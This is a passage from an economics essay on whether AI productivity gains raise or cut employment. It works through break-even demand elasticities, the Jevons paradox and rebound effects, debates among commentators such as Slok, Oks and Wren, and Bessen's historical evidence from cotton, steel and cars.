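At an elasticity of 2, that price cut raises sales to about 1,181 reports, and the firm needs about 95 analysts. With the same software and the same elasticity, it needed 125 when wages were the only cost. Clients spend 9 per cent more than before, but the share that goes to analysts' wages falls from 40 per cent to 35.

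The break-even point for this case comes from the same reasoning as Bessen's, with two more terms. Let *s* be labour's share of cost and *r* the pass-through, meaning the share of the saving that reaches customers as a lower price. A small productivity gain of *g* per cent cuts cost by *s* × *g* per cent and the price by *r* × *s* × *g* per cent. Sales rise by *ε* times that. Headcount therefore changes by *g* × (*ε* × *r* × *s* − 1) per cent, which is zero when

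break-even elasticity = 1 ÷ (*r* × *s*).

If labour is 40 per cent of cost and cost savings are fully passed on in prices, keeping headcount steady after a small productivity gain requires a price elasticity of demand of 2.5. For the full 25 per cent gain, the required elasticity is about 2.7, because analysts become a smaller share of the cost as they get faster, so the last part of the gain cuts the price by less than the first.

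| Labour's share of cost | Saving passed on | Fall in price | Analysts at elasticity 2 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | all | 20% | 125 | 1.0 |
| 100% | half | 10% | 99 | 2.1 |
| 80% | all | 16% | 113 | 1.3 |
| 80% | half | 8% | 95 | 2.7 |
| 40% | all | 8% | 95 | 2.7 |
| 40% | half | 4% | 87 | 5.5 |

So the popular rule that jobs grow when elasticity exceeds 1 is also too optimistic. Even an elasticity of 2, which means customers respond strongly to price, falls clearly short of keeping headcount steady in half of these rows.

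The *s* in the formula covers only the workers whom the software speeds up. In the earlier example the firm also had 60 other staff, such as salespeople and editors. If their work grows in step with the number of reports, the firm would need about 71 of them to handle 18 per cent more reports. It would then employ about 165 people, up from 160, despite having five fewer analysts.

A low labour share also limits how far demand can respond. Even if analysts cost nothing, the price of a report could fall by only 40 per cent, which at an elasticity of 2 would raise sales to 2.8 times their old level. Output per analyst has no such limit. The firm would need 78 analysts if output per analyst doubled, and 24 if it rose tenfold. This qualifies Bessen's point about faster change, because at an elasticity of 2 and with full pass-through, further gains add jobs only while the affected workers' pay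 is more than half of the total cost. Repeated gains push that share down, so employment in a job can grow for years and then start to shrink, even though customers are as responsive to price as before.

### Who gets the saving

Korinek (2022), in *How innovation affects labor markets*, separates a technology's direct effect, the labour it saves at constant output, from its demand effect, which depends on what the firm does with its price. If the firm leaves its price unchanged, its profits rise but its clients have no new reason to buy, so the demand effect is zero. In the formula, *r* is then zero, and no elasticity is high enough to keep headcount steady.

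Weak competition, the usual reason to expect low pass-through, does not always cause it. In Korinek's model, a monopolist facing constant elasticity of demand charges a fixed multiple of its cost, so an 8 per cent fall in cost still lowers the price by 8 per cent. Pass-through is incomplete when customers become less responsive as the price drops, or when the price can't move, for example because a contract fixes it. It is also incomplete for a while in any market where rivals take time to adopt the same software, because competitors aren't yet forcing the first firm to pass on its savings.

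In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021) studied French manufacturers between 1995 and 2017. Firms that automated more charged lower prices but also made higher profits, which suggests that they passed only some of the gain on to customers.

Part of the saving also goes to the AI supplier. If the firm's AI bill equals half of the wages it saves, as in J.P. Morgan's scenario, only half of the saving is left to pass on. With labour at 40 per cent of cost, the price falls by 4 per cent even if the firm passes on all of that, and at an elasticity of 2 it needs 87 analysts. If the firm instead keeps half of what remains, the price falls by 2 per cent, the firm needs 83 analysts and the break-even elasticity is about 11.

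Firms have been paying far less than that. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes a study of nearly 22,000 firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Among firms that had started paying for AI, the third that spent most averaged $33 per employee a month, and the rest about $3. At $33, the firm with 160 staff would pay about $5,300 a month and save $160,000 a month by needing 20 fewer analysts at constant output. At those prices, the AI bill hardly changes the break-even point. It would matter more if firms moved from subscriptions to large numbers of AI agents, which use far more computing.

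Some of the money spent on the technology also pays for workers. Korinek gives the invented example of a fast-food chain with 200,000 restaurant workers and 2,000 graduates at its headquarters. A burger-flipping robot lets the chain serve the same number of customers with 10 per cent fewer restaurant workers, but it has to hire 500 more people at headquarters to develop and maintain the technology. The chain cuts its prices by 4 per cent, and Korinek assumes that sales rise by 11.1 per cent, exactly enough to bring restaurant jobs back to 200,000. This requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.8, which is high for burgers.

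### Demand that grows for other reasons

Demand can also rise for reasons unrelated to price. In the case with 95 analysts, a further 6 per cent rise in demand from any source would bring the firm back to 100. Population growth or new rules requiring companies to commission more reports could produce that rise.

Rising incomes also increase demand, but more for some goods and services than others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that richer households do not necessarily buy more cars or fridges, while their spending on health care tends to grow faster than their income. They add that AI would hurt job growth more than standard growth models suggest if it mainly automated the sectors where demand responds little.

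Radiology is often cited as a job that survived AI, and its survival is partly explained by demand that has nothing to do with AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. Demand for them has risen since then, and Chicago Booth Review reports that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. It attributes this partly to an ageing population. Older people need more scans whether or not AI makes scans cheaper, so the shortage of radiologists is poor evidence that demand for scans is elastic. A backlog also means that faster radiologists have more work waiting at the current price, so steps 2 to 4 of the argument do not have to happen.

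Growth from other causes makes "steady" ambiguous, as it did with J.P. Morgan's 24 million jobs. If demand for reports would have risen by 25 per cent anyway and the software does not change the price, the firm keeps its 100 analysts, but without the software it would have hired 25 more.

### Better reports

AI may improve the work as well as make it cheaper. Bessen lists quality, customisation and speed of delivery among the ways that technology raises demand. Korinek treats a better product as a larger quantity of the old one. If each report becomes 10 per cent more useful at the same price, clients in effect pay about 9 per cent less for what they get.

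Here too, an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. At an elasticity of 2, the 10 per cent improvement raises the number of reports clients buy by 10 per cent, which would take the firm from 95 analysts to 104. At 0.5 it lowers the number, because a client with modest needs can manage with fewer reports if each one is more useful. With labour at 40 per cent of cost, the firm would go from 83 analysts to 80.

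A tool can also make it possible to sell work that was previously too expensive for clients, and an elasticity estimated from the old product would not include that new demand. Baslandze, in a survey of corporate finance chiefs, finds that AI raises labour productivity mainly through innovation and higher demand. If that is right, part of the recorded rise in output per worker comes from extra sales and saves no labour. In the example, each analyst produces 25 per cent more reports. A firm that reports 25 per cent more *revenue* per analyst may simply be charging more for better work, which gives it no reason to cut jobs. On balance, the firms in the survey expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term.

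### One firm's customers and the whole market

Price elasticity is usually higher for a single firm than for its industry, because a firm that cuts its price alone also takes business from its rivals. When all firms cut their prices together, their sales grow only as much as the whole market does.

Korinek gives a formula for the difference. If a firm has a share *λ* of its market's revenue, customers switch between firms with elasticity *η*, and the market as a whole has elasticity *σ*, the firm's own elasticity is

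(1 − *λ*) × *η* + *λ* × *σ*.

A firm with 10 per cent of the market faces a demand elasticity of 3.65 if customers switch readily between firms (*η* = 4) and demand in the market as a whole is inelastic (*σ* = 0.5). If wages are the only cost and this firm alone becomes 1 per cent more productive, its headcount grows by 2.65 per cent, while each rival loses 0.35 per cent of its sales and staff. Headcount across the industry falls by 0.05 per cent. Once the software has made every firm 1 per cent more productive, each employs 0.5 per cent fewer people than at the start.

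The same happens on a larger scale with the hypothetical fast-food chain. Its restaurant jobs return to 200,000 and its food suppliers hire about 2,600 more workers, but its competitors cut about 16,500. Korinek's elasticity of 2.8 applies only to the chain, which took much of its sales growth from other restaurants.

Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in French firms. They measured automation by the value of a firm's industrial equipment. To isolate its effect, they used changes in the productivity of foreign machine makers, which made machines more attractive to some firms than to others. A 1 per cent rise in automation raised a firm's employment by about 0.4 per cent and reduced its competitors' employment. Total employment also rose by about 0.4 per cent in industries that faced strong import competition. In industries with little import competition, the estimated effect was 0.17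 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

They explain the difference by which competitors lose sales. From changes in prices and sales, they calculate that customers switch between French and foreign suppliers with an elasticity of about 6, close to other economists' estimates for traded goods. Estimates for switching between domestic industries are nearer 1. French industries that automated could grow by taking sales from foreign ones, and the study does not measure jobs lost abroad. An accountancy practice whose rivals and clients are all in the same country looks more like the sheltered industries. The comparison is loose, though, because the study's measure of automation covers factory machinery but not office or computer equipment.

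The gap between the two elasticities also gives firms a reason to automate more than is good for them as a group. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals, but the gains cancel when they all do it. Each firm also loses only a fraction of the spending its former staff cut, since most of that money went to other companies. Firms automate more when AI is more productive, but prices also fall, and the paper does not argue that more productive AI makes people worse off overall.

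### A simulated labour market

In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026), Fofanah tested the role of elasticity by simulating a search-and-matching model, in which people and vacancies take time to find each other. The market has 300 people and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. Partway through, AI systems enter as applicants. They cost 70 per cent of a human wage and can apply to five firms at once, while a person applies to about one. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and dismiss a person when an AI system would save more than the cost of firing. Fofanah ran each version 30 times and compared it with the same market without AI.

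| Price elasticity | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Fall in number of people employed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The effect in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Fofanah stopped firms from adding positions, which is the flat-demand case, unemployment rose by 23.7 points. Unemployment rose much less when demand responded, but AI still raised it at elasticities of 1.5, 2 and 4, all well above Bessen's threshold.

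One reason is that in Bessen's model AI makes each worker faster and every extra sale needs some human labour, whereas in Fofanah's an AI system fills a whole position and competes with people for the new positions that growth creates. At an elasticity of 2, firms in Fofanah's model ended up with about 312 positions instead of 250. AI held just over a third of them, leaving about 204 for people, compared with roughly 216 people employed without AI. When AI takes a third of all positions, filled positions must grow by about half to keep the same number of people employed, but in this run they grew by about 44 per cent. Wages in the model are also fixed, so people cannot regain jobs by accepting lower pay.

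Fofanah's elasticity is also a different quantity. It describes the demand facing a single firm, or how far the firm must cut its price to sell more. It has to be above 1 in this kind of model, because a firm with inelastic demand could always earn more by selling less. It doesn't measure how elastic the market as a whole is. In the model, each firm's demand curve stays the same when the other 24 expand, so all 25 can grow at once without taking customers from each other. Real firms with an elasticity of 8 would grow mostly by taking each other's customers. The near-zero losses in the bottom row are therefore a poor guide to an industry in which every firm adopts AI and customers want only a little more.

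Unemployment rose more when AI was more expensive, the opposite of what people usually expect. It rose by 9.2 points when AI cost as much as a person, more than twice the rise when AI cost 70 per cent of the wage. At the higher price, firms dismissed nobody, but they had no savings to spend on expansion, and AI applicants still won many of the vacancies. In J.P. Morgan's calculation, which leaves out any growth in firms' sales, cheaper AI displaces more people.

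Fofanah's equal-cost result depends on firms continuing to adopt AI that saves them no money, which real firms might not do. He describes his parameters as stylised and does not offer the figures as forecasts. Even without AI, more than a quarter of the people in his model are out of work.

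## Rebound effects and the Jevons paradox

When an industry needs less of a resource for each thing it makes, its products get cheaper, and it may sell so many more of them that it uses more of the resource in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who made the argument about British coal in the 1860s. People who expect AI to create office jobs often cite it, with labor as the resource.

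### Jevons and coal

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that the country's coal would run out. Others replied that better engines and furnaces would make it last. William Stanley Jevons, in *The Coal Question* (1865), called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that economical use of fuel meant using less of it.

Jevons explained the mechanism with blast furnaces. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, iron-making becomes more profitable and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. Jevons expected the additional furnaces to burn more coal than the efficiency gains saved, so total coal use would rise. Where that didn't happen within one industry, he thought its growth would still raise coal use in others.

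Jevons's best figures came from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds. Their total coal use then rose tenfold, so they must have been making at least 30 times as much iron. He also collected records of steam engines. In 1769 an average engine could raise about 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on 84 pounds of coal. By 1859 the best engines could raise 80 million pounds, apparently on 112 pounds of coal, which is about 11 times as much work per pound. The average Cornish engine had improved about sevenfold. Jevons wrote that Thomas Savery's early engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". It wasted so much heat that it cost too much to run.

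These figures compare coal use before and after the improvements. Jevons did not estimate how much coal Britain would have burned without them, and Britain's population and trade were growing anyway. He also left out household fires, which burned about a third of the country's coal, and accepted that most of any coal saved there would stay in the ground. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts that John Maynard Keynes later called the coal argument "over-strained and exaggerated". British coal output still kept rising for nearly 50 years after the book appeared. It peaked in 1913 and fell by around 2 per cent a year afterwards, according to Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question*.

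### How large rebounds are

Energy economists now measure the effect as a percentage of the saving that engineers expected:

rebound = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100 per cent.

Suppose a new boiler is expected to cut a factory's coal use by 20 per cent. If coal use falls by only 10 per cent, the rebound is 50 per cent. If it does not fall at all, the rebound is 100 per cent, and if it rises by 5 per cent, the rebound is 125 per cent. Economists call a rebound above 100 per cent "backfire", and only backfire is a Jevons paradox.

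The same formula applies to staff. The software in the earlier example should have reduced the number of analysts the firm needed from 100 to 80. When clients ordered 10 per cent more reports, the firm needed 88, so the reduction was 12 instead of 20 and the rebound was 40 per cent.

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) separates three kinds of rebound, which add up to the economy-wide effect. The table gives examples for cars, similar to the paper's, and the nearest equivalents for analysts.

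| Kind of rebound | More efficient cars | Faster analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | People drive more because each mile costs less | Clients order more reports because each one costs less |
| Indirect | Drivers spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make | Clients spend the money they save on other things that take labour to make |
| Macroeconomic | Drivers buy less fuel, so its price falls and other people use more | Firms want fewer analysts, so their pay falls and other employers hire more |

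Only the direct rebound effect reliably creates work for analysts. The indirect effect creates work for people who produce the other goods and services that customers buy with the money they save, and the macroeconomic effect keeps analysts employed by lowering their wages.

Direct rebounds in energy are usually well below 100 per cent. The OECD's *The rebound effect in road transport* combines 76 studies and finds an average of about 12 per cent in the short run and 32 per cent in the long run. For households, *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,118 estimates and finds an average of 41 to 52 per cent for direct and indirect effects together.

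Economists disagree more about the economy as a whole. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013), in *The rebound effect is overplayed*, put the total rebound at no more than 60 per cent. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, found little support for backfire but thought economists still understood macroeconomic rebound poorly. Brockway and colleagues later reviewed 33 studies. The 21 that simulated whole economies gave an average rebound of 58 per cent, and the 12 that used other methods gave 71 per cent.

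Six of the 33 give a central estimate above 100 per cent for at least one place or industry. Three of these exceed 100 per cent only for a single country or for particular industries. The other three cover Scotland, the United States (102 per cent) and an average of 40 countries, whose individual results run from −2,716 to +636 per cent, a range the reviewers call implausible. The Scottish estimate is high because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so cheaper production brings in many more customers. A similar exercise gave about 30 per cent for the United Kingdom as a whole, which exports little electricity. For the same reason, a firm that wins clients from its rivals gets a large rebound in staff, while its industry as a whole does not.

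Some newer estimates are higher. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, estimated that almost all of the energy saved by an unexpected improvement in American energy efficiency disappeared within about three years, and that in the 1990s energy use ended up higher than before. Santetti cites similar work that found a rebound of 100 per cent for the United States, and 78 to 101 per cent for a group of the United States and four European countries. This method treats a drop in energy use as an efficiency gain if changes in GDP and energy prices do not explain it. It could therefore mistake a mild winter for an efficiency gain, and the later return to normal energy use for rebound. Stern (2025), in *The rebound effect*, writes that more research is needed to confirm or refute these results.

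Most of the evidence therefore points to economy-wide rebounds of 50 per cent or more, with backfire uncommon. If office work rebounded by 60 per cent, a tool that could eliminate 20 of 100 jobs would eliminate eight. But office work may not behave like energy. For a small productivity gain, the direct rebound equals the price elasticity multiplied by the pass-through and by the resource's share of cost, so a rebound of 100 per cent is equivalent to the break-even condition. Wages are most of the cost of a legal opinion, while fuel is only part of the cost of driving, so the same price elasticity would produce a larger rebound in legal work, which strengthens the case for job growth.

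### Which resource AI saves

Jevons compared coal to labour. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work "for the moment" but eventually creates more jobs, because customers want more of the cheaper products. His example was seamstresses. He said they had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived, but he gave no figures. A seamstress still had to guide the cloth, so every additional shirt took some of her time.

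The same chapter also describes efficient machines replacing workers. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they could hardly compete with horses. Jevons expected better engines to take over ploughing from horses, reduce sailing ships to a minor role and replace more hand labour. Coal use grew partly because engines did work that horses, wind and people had done.

*The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who tells workers to ask whether they are coal or a horse. DeLong points out that the steam engine made coal owners rich and horse breeders poor. American farms had about 26.5 million horses and other equines in 1915, before tractors took over most of their work. Food production kept growing without the horses.

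If a machine does the work, computing power corresponds to coal in Jevons's argument. If AI becomes cheaper to run, people will probably use much more of it, which would be a Jevons paradox in its original form. The number of people employed could still rise or fall.

Suppose a law firm drafts 1,000 contracts a month and each takes a lawyer ten hours, for a total of 10,000 hours. AI cuts the time per contract to four hours, the price falls, and clients order 2,000 contracts a month. The lawyers now work 8,000 hours, a saving of 20 per cent. If orders had stayed at 1,000, the saving would have been 60 per cent, so the rebound is 67 per cent.

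Now suppose the firm also starts selling very cheap standard contracts to small businesses that never used a lawyer. AI writes 8,000 of these a month and nobody at the firm reads them. Output is now ten times what it was, matching the growth in Scottish ironmakers' coal use, but the lawyers still work 8,000 hours because AI does all of the additional work. *The Jevons Misunderstanding* argues more generally that the paradox explains why demand can expand but not who gains from the expansion. If each contract needed even 15 minutes of a lawyer's time, the 8,000 contracts would bring back the missing 2,000 hours.

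The Jevons paradox protects jobs only where human labour is the input whose use expands. This has to be measured in hours of human work, because the number of documents, lines of code or customers served can rise while those hours fall.

### Lawyers, accountants and programmers

In April 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, applied the paradox to professional work, calling it the "Jevons employment effect". He argued that as AI makes legal, consulting and financial services cheaper, customers will buy more of them, and the numbers of firms and workers will both grow.

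In *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, Angelo (2026) reported the argument for Fortune and objected to it. Angelo's objection was that steam engines created new uses for coal, but cheaper legal memos and consulting slides might not create new uses for those services, because firms may already be buying most of what they want. Angelo also argued that an industry can grow while its junior staff do worse, so a country could have more lawyers but fewer law-firm associates.

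Slok credited start-ups founded by recent graduates for a fall in unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24, from 9.2 per cent in September 2025 to 5.6 per cent in March 2026. Angelo replied that this reflects people starting companies, not law firms and accountancy practices hiring. The start-ups also support only half of Slok's prediction, because if three graduates with AI win work that used to occupy ten people at a large firm, there is one more firm but seven fewer people doing that work.

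David Oks made a broader version of Slok's case in an essay in early 2026. He argued that demand for most of what people produce is much more elastic than it looks, using software as his main example and extending the argument to legal services, business services and media. People who repeat the argument tend to leave out his condition that it holds "as long as humans are complementary to the production process", meaning that production still requires people as well as machines.

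Clay Wren replied in *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*. Wren accepted the software example, because software is a general-purpose tool, but called document review, tax preparation and freelance video editing "bounded markets" in which higher productivity leads fairly directly to fewer jobs. The American film and video industry employs about 430,000 people, many of whom do the work between someone's idea and the viewer. Wren concluded that "the demand elasticity is in the content, not in the labor", and expects AI to produce far more video without most of these workers.

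Wren makes two objections that need different evidence. The first is that customers will not want much more, which economists call satiation. Demand for document review only has to exceed the break-even elasticity to overcome this objection. Wren asks whether anyone believes that demand is infinitely elastic, but does not estimate whether it exceeds break-even. The second objection is that customers will want much more and AI will supply it, as in Wren's example of the law firm with 8,000 standard contracts. Even very high elasticity does not answer this objection, because AI would do the extra work.

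*The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, an essay that defends Oks, answers the first objection well. It mainly argues that firms will use AI to sell new products as well as to make existing ones with fewer people. For example, the law firm A&O Shearman launched an AI tool for drafting and negotiating contracts in 2023, and hundreds of firms now use it. Tax advisers plan to offer more detailed forecasts and more scenarios. Small studios might make films to order for a family party. These examples are evidence that customers want more, but they are weaker evidence about jobs, since a contract tool that hundreds of firms use could save more hours of work in those firms than it creates at A&O Shearman.

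The essay's response to the second objection is based on what AI could not yet do. According to the essay, no wholly AI-made film or series has come close to Hollywood's cultural or economic impact, and making anything good will take skilled editors and designers. That was a fair description in early 2026, but it could change as the tools improve.

Oks became more cautious. At the end of his March 2026 piece *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, he remains optimistic about the human future but advises against taking comfort from the history of past technologies.

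### Spending the savings elsewhere

Even if AI cuts the number of lawyers, the indirect rebound could leave total employment unchanged, because clients who pay less for contracts buy more of other things, which supports jobs elsewhere. Most claims that AI will not cause mass unemployment depend on this effect. The venture capital firm a16z accepts that cheap fossil fuels put whalers and woodchoppers out of business, but argues that falling costs also make new products viable, which increases demand.

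A ton of coal can be used in any furnace, but workers can't move so easily to wherever demand grows. Wren compares AI with the shift of manufacturing to China, which made goods cheaper for almost everyone but put many American factory workers out of work. The essay defending Oks replies that most Americans gained and that service jobs grew. But it also cites research by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who found that between 6 and 33 per cent of Americans lived in areas where the job losses from Chinese imports lowered income per head on balance. The author thinks office workers would cope better, because they are more educated and live in places with more kinds of employer.

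Citrini Research's February 2026 scenario describes how the indirect rebound could fail. It is an imagined look back from June 2028, by which time American unemployment has passed 10 per cent. Firms replace office staff with AI, the former staff spend less, and other firms lose sales. Those firms protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff, which reduces spending again.

A simple example shows when this could happen. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who costs $100,000 a year with AI that costs $50,000, the ratio in J.P. Morgan's scenario. The employee used to spend $90,000 a year and now spends $40,000 out of savings and unemployment benefits, so their spending falls by $50,000. Half of the firm's $100,000 now goes to the AI company and its suppliers, and half to the firm's customers and shareholders. If these recipients spend more than half of the $100,000, including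 on new data centres, total spending rises. If they spend less, other firms lose sales. Without savings or benefits, the employee would cut spending by the full $90,000, and the recipients would have to spend nine-tenths of the money to make up for it.

Shareholders tend to be richer than employees and to spend less of each extra dollar, which supports Citrini's case. Heavy investment in data centres weakens it, as does the fact that central banks can cut interest rates and governments can raise benefits, although both measures take time. a16z's reply about what people would like to buy is largely irrelevant in the short run, because Citrini's scenario concerns people who can't afford to buy it.

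The trading firm Citadel Securities replied in the same month by pointing to online vacancies for software engineers, which had been recovering since the middle of 2025 but were still below their pre-pandemic level. The recovery is evidence that the spiral had not started, but it doesn't show that the spiral couldn't start later.

### What each side has to assume

| Position | What has to be true |
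|---|---|
| Slok and Oks: cheaper services mean more professional jobs | Customers have a lot of work they can't afford at today's prices; the savings reach them; and each additional piece of work still takes a good deal of human time |
| Wren: higher productivity cuts jobs in many professions | Customers already buy nearly all they want, or AI does most of the additional work |
| a16z: total employment holds up | People spend the savings on things that need human workers, and displaced staff can do that work |
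| Citrini: job losses feed on themselves | Those who receive the savings spend too little of them; layoffs come faster than new jobs; and governments and central banks do too little to offset the fall in spending |

Slok's argument requires all three of its conditions to hold, while Wren's requires only one of two. But Slok's conditions may well hold in some professions and not others, so a profession that meets them could grow even while total white-collar employment shrinks.

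In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the policy researcher Tawil reduces the debate over AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will reliably complete many work tasks, and how strong and fast job creation will be. Tawil sorts the best-known participants by their answers, with the investor Marc Andreessen among the "excited" and Amodei among the "alarmed". The Jevons argument is an answer to the second question, but it depends on the first. As AI becomes more reliable, each additional contract needs less human time, so clients have to order more contracts to keep the same number of lawyers busy.

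## Why demand grows for some services and stalls for others

American cotton mills needed less labour for each yard of cloth in almost every decade from the early 1800s onwards. They kept hiring for about a century anyway, but later shed most of their workers. James Bessen, the economist who derived the break-even elasticity of 1, studied cotton, steel and cars and concluded that productivity gains began to reduce employment when customers stopped responding to lower prices.

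### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of American data. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Making a hundred times as much cloth with workers thirty times as productive takes more than three times as many workers.

The number of production workers making woven cotton and synthetic cloth fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Over the same period, the number in steelworks fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Employment in car factories also rose and then fell, but it peaked almost a century after employment in textiles.

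Bessen writes that in the early 1800s the average adult owned one set of clothes. Cloth was expensive, and families made much of it themselves. When machines made cloth cheaper, people bought far more. By the mid-twentieth century, most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and furniture, so demand was satiated and further price cuts added little to sales.

### How a spread of uses changes the elasticity

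Bessen's model builds on an observation the French engineer Jules Dupuit made in 1844, that people value the same good differently in different uses. When stone gets cheaper, the builders who already use it pay less, and other people start using it instead of brick or wood, or to pave roads.

In the model, a customer has many possible uses for a product and buys enough for every use worth more than the price. At a high price, few uses qualify and many others are worth slightly less than the price, so a small price cut raises sales by a large percentage. At a low price, the customer already buys for nearly every use, so a further cut adds little to sales.

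Suppose the clients of the firm with 100 analysts have about 7,400 possible uses for a report each month. A few are worth thousands of dollars, many are worth very little, and the average is $400. If the values follow an exponential distribution, one of the shapes Bessen considers, the elasticity at any price is the price divided by the average value. As before, wages are the only cost and clients receive the whole saving.

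| Price of a report | Reports per analyst | Reports sold a month | Elasticity at that price | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 |
| $400 | 20 | 2,718 | 1 | 136 |
| $200 | 40 | 4,482 | 0.5 | 112 |
| $100 | 80 | 5,755 | 0.25 | 72 |
| $50 | 160 | 6,521 | 0.13 | 41 |

The firm adds 36 analysts when output per analyst first doubles, then loses some with every further doubling, even though clients' tastes never change and sales rise in every row. A forecaster who measured an elasticity of 2 at $800 and assumed it would stay constant would expect the firm to employ 1,600 analysts by the last row.

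Bessen proves that with normal, lognormal and uniform distributions there is also a price above which the elasticity of demand exceeds 1 and below which it is less than 1. An industry that starts above that price and keeps getting more productive will first gain jobs and then lose them, while one that starts below it will only lose them.

### The estimated elasticities

Bessen fitted the model to consumption per head in the three industries, assuming a lognormal distribution of values. He calls the resulting elasticities very rough.

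| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Halving the price of cloth would more than quadruple sales at a demand elasticity of 2.13, but would raise them by only about 1.4 per cent at 0.02. In the second case, the mills would need just over half as many workers.

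The model explains at least 98 per cent of the variation in consumption in each industry, although many curves would fit such long, smooth trends. The more important finding is that a single, unchanging spread of uses can produce both the rise and the fall. Bessen then calculated employment from predicted demand, population, imports, productivity and working hours. The estimates closely match actual employment, apart from interruptions such as the Great Depression.

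### Income, trade and new products

Rising incomes are the main rival explanation. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on necessities such as food and clothing, a pattern economists call Engel's law. This could explain why textile jobs declined in the twentieth century, but it can't easily explain why people bought cotton so eagerly in the nineteenth, when they were poorer and clothing was just as necessary.

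Prices also changed much more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold after inflation, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and the price of cloth fell about a thousandfold. The timing also suggests that prices mattered more than incomes, because consumption took off after particular inventions: the power loom, which reached American mills in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process in 1856 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. Income still matters in the model, because customers respond to the price of cloth relative to their wages.

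In the nineteenth century, output per worker grew by about 3 per cent a year in cotton and steel, against 2.3 to 2.6 per cent in grain farming, yet factories were gaining workers. This is evidence against the theory that manufacturing later lost jobs because its productivity grew faster than that of other industries.

Trade explains part of the decline. Employment fell below Bessen's predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, as imports grew. American manufacturing employment fell from a peak of 19.5 million in 1979 to 12.6 million in March 2026, according to GlobeSt, a property news site summarising a column by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times. Burn-Murdoch blames saturated demand, but foreign competition grew over the same years, so the total doesn't show how many jobs were lost to each.

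New products can also restart growth in demand by creating new uses. Bessen notes that people who predicted mass unemployment from earlier technologies consistently failed to foresee these uses.

### From factories to offices

Bessen does not assume that markets for AI-assisted services resemble those for cloth or steel. The three industries he studied all became very large, which makes them a favourable sample. An industry whose demand was already met when machines arrived would not have had the early boom.

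His model also requires that the product have no close substitute, or that the substitute's price stay roughly the same. AI breaks this condition because it makes professional work cheaper and also makes it easier for customers to do the work themselves. Cotton mills gained customers from families who had been weaving at home, whereas a law firm could lose clients who use AI to draft their own documents.

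Productivity may also grow at a different speed with AI than it did in cotton mills. In the analyst example, employment peaks when output per analyst has doubled. At the 3 per cent a year that cotton mills achieved, doubling takes about 23 years. At 25 per cent it takes about three, and an analyst hired during the boom would still be early in their career when the cuts began. Bessen limited his conclusions to the next ten or twenty years because he thought AI could saturate markets such as finance and health care if it cut their costs quickly.

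### Software

Software is the usual example of a service with large unmet demand. Burn-Murdoch points out that developers have become far more efficient since the 1990s, yet their numbers have grown because customers' use of software grew even faster. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) suggests that more demand could come from programs for individual or temporary needs, which used to cost more to write than they were worth. These are the low-value uses in Bessen's model. The 2026 paper leaves open whether they will increase demand disproportionately.

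AI coding tools have led to more software. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store each year fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024. It then rose by 30 per cent in 2025 to nearly 600,000, and the number added in the first quarter of 2026 was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Tilley (2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that most of the surge comes from people with little or no coding experience.

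How much more software reaches users is a separate question. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

| Measure of output | Multiple of its previous level |
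|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

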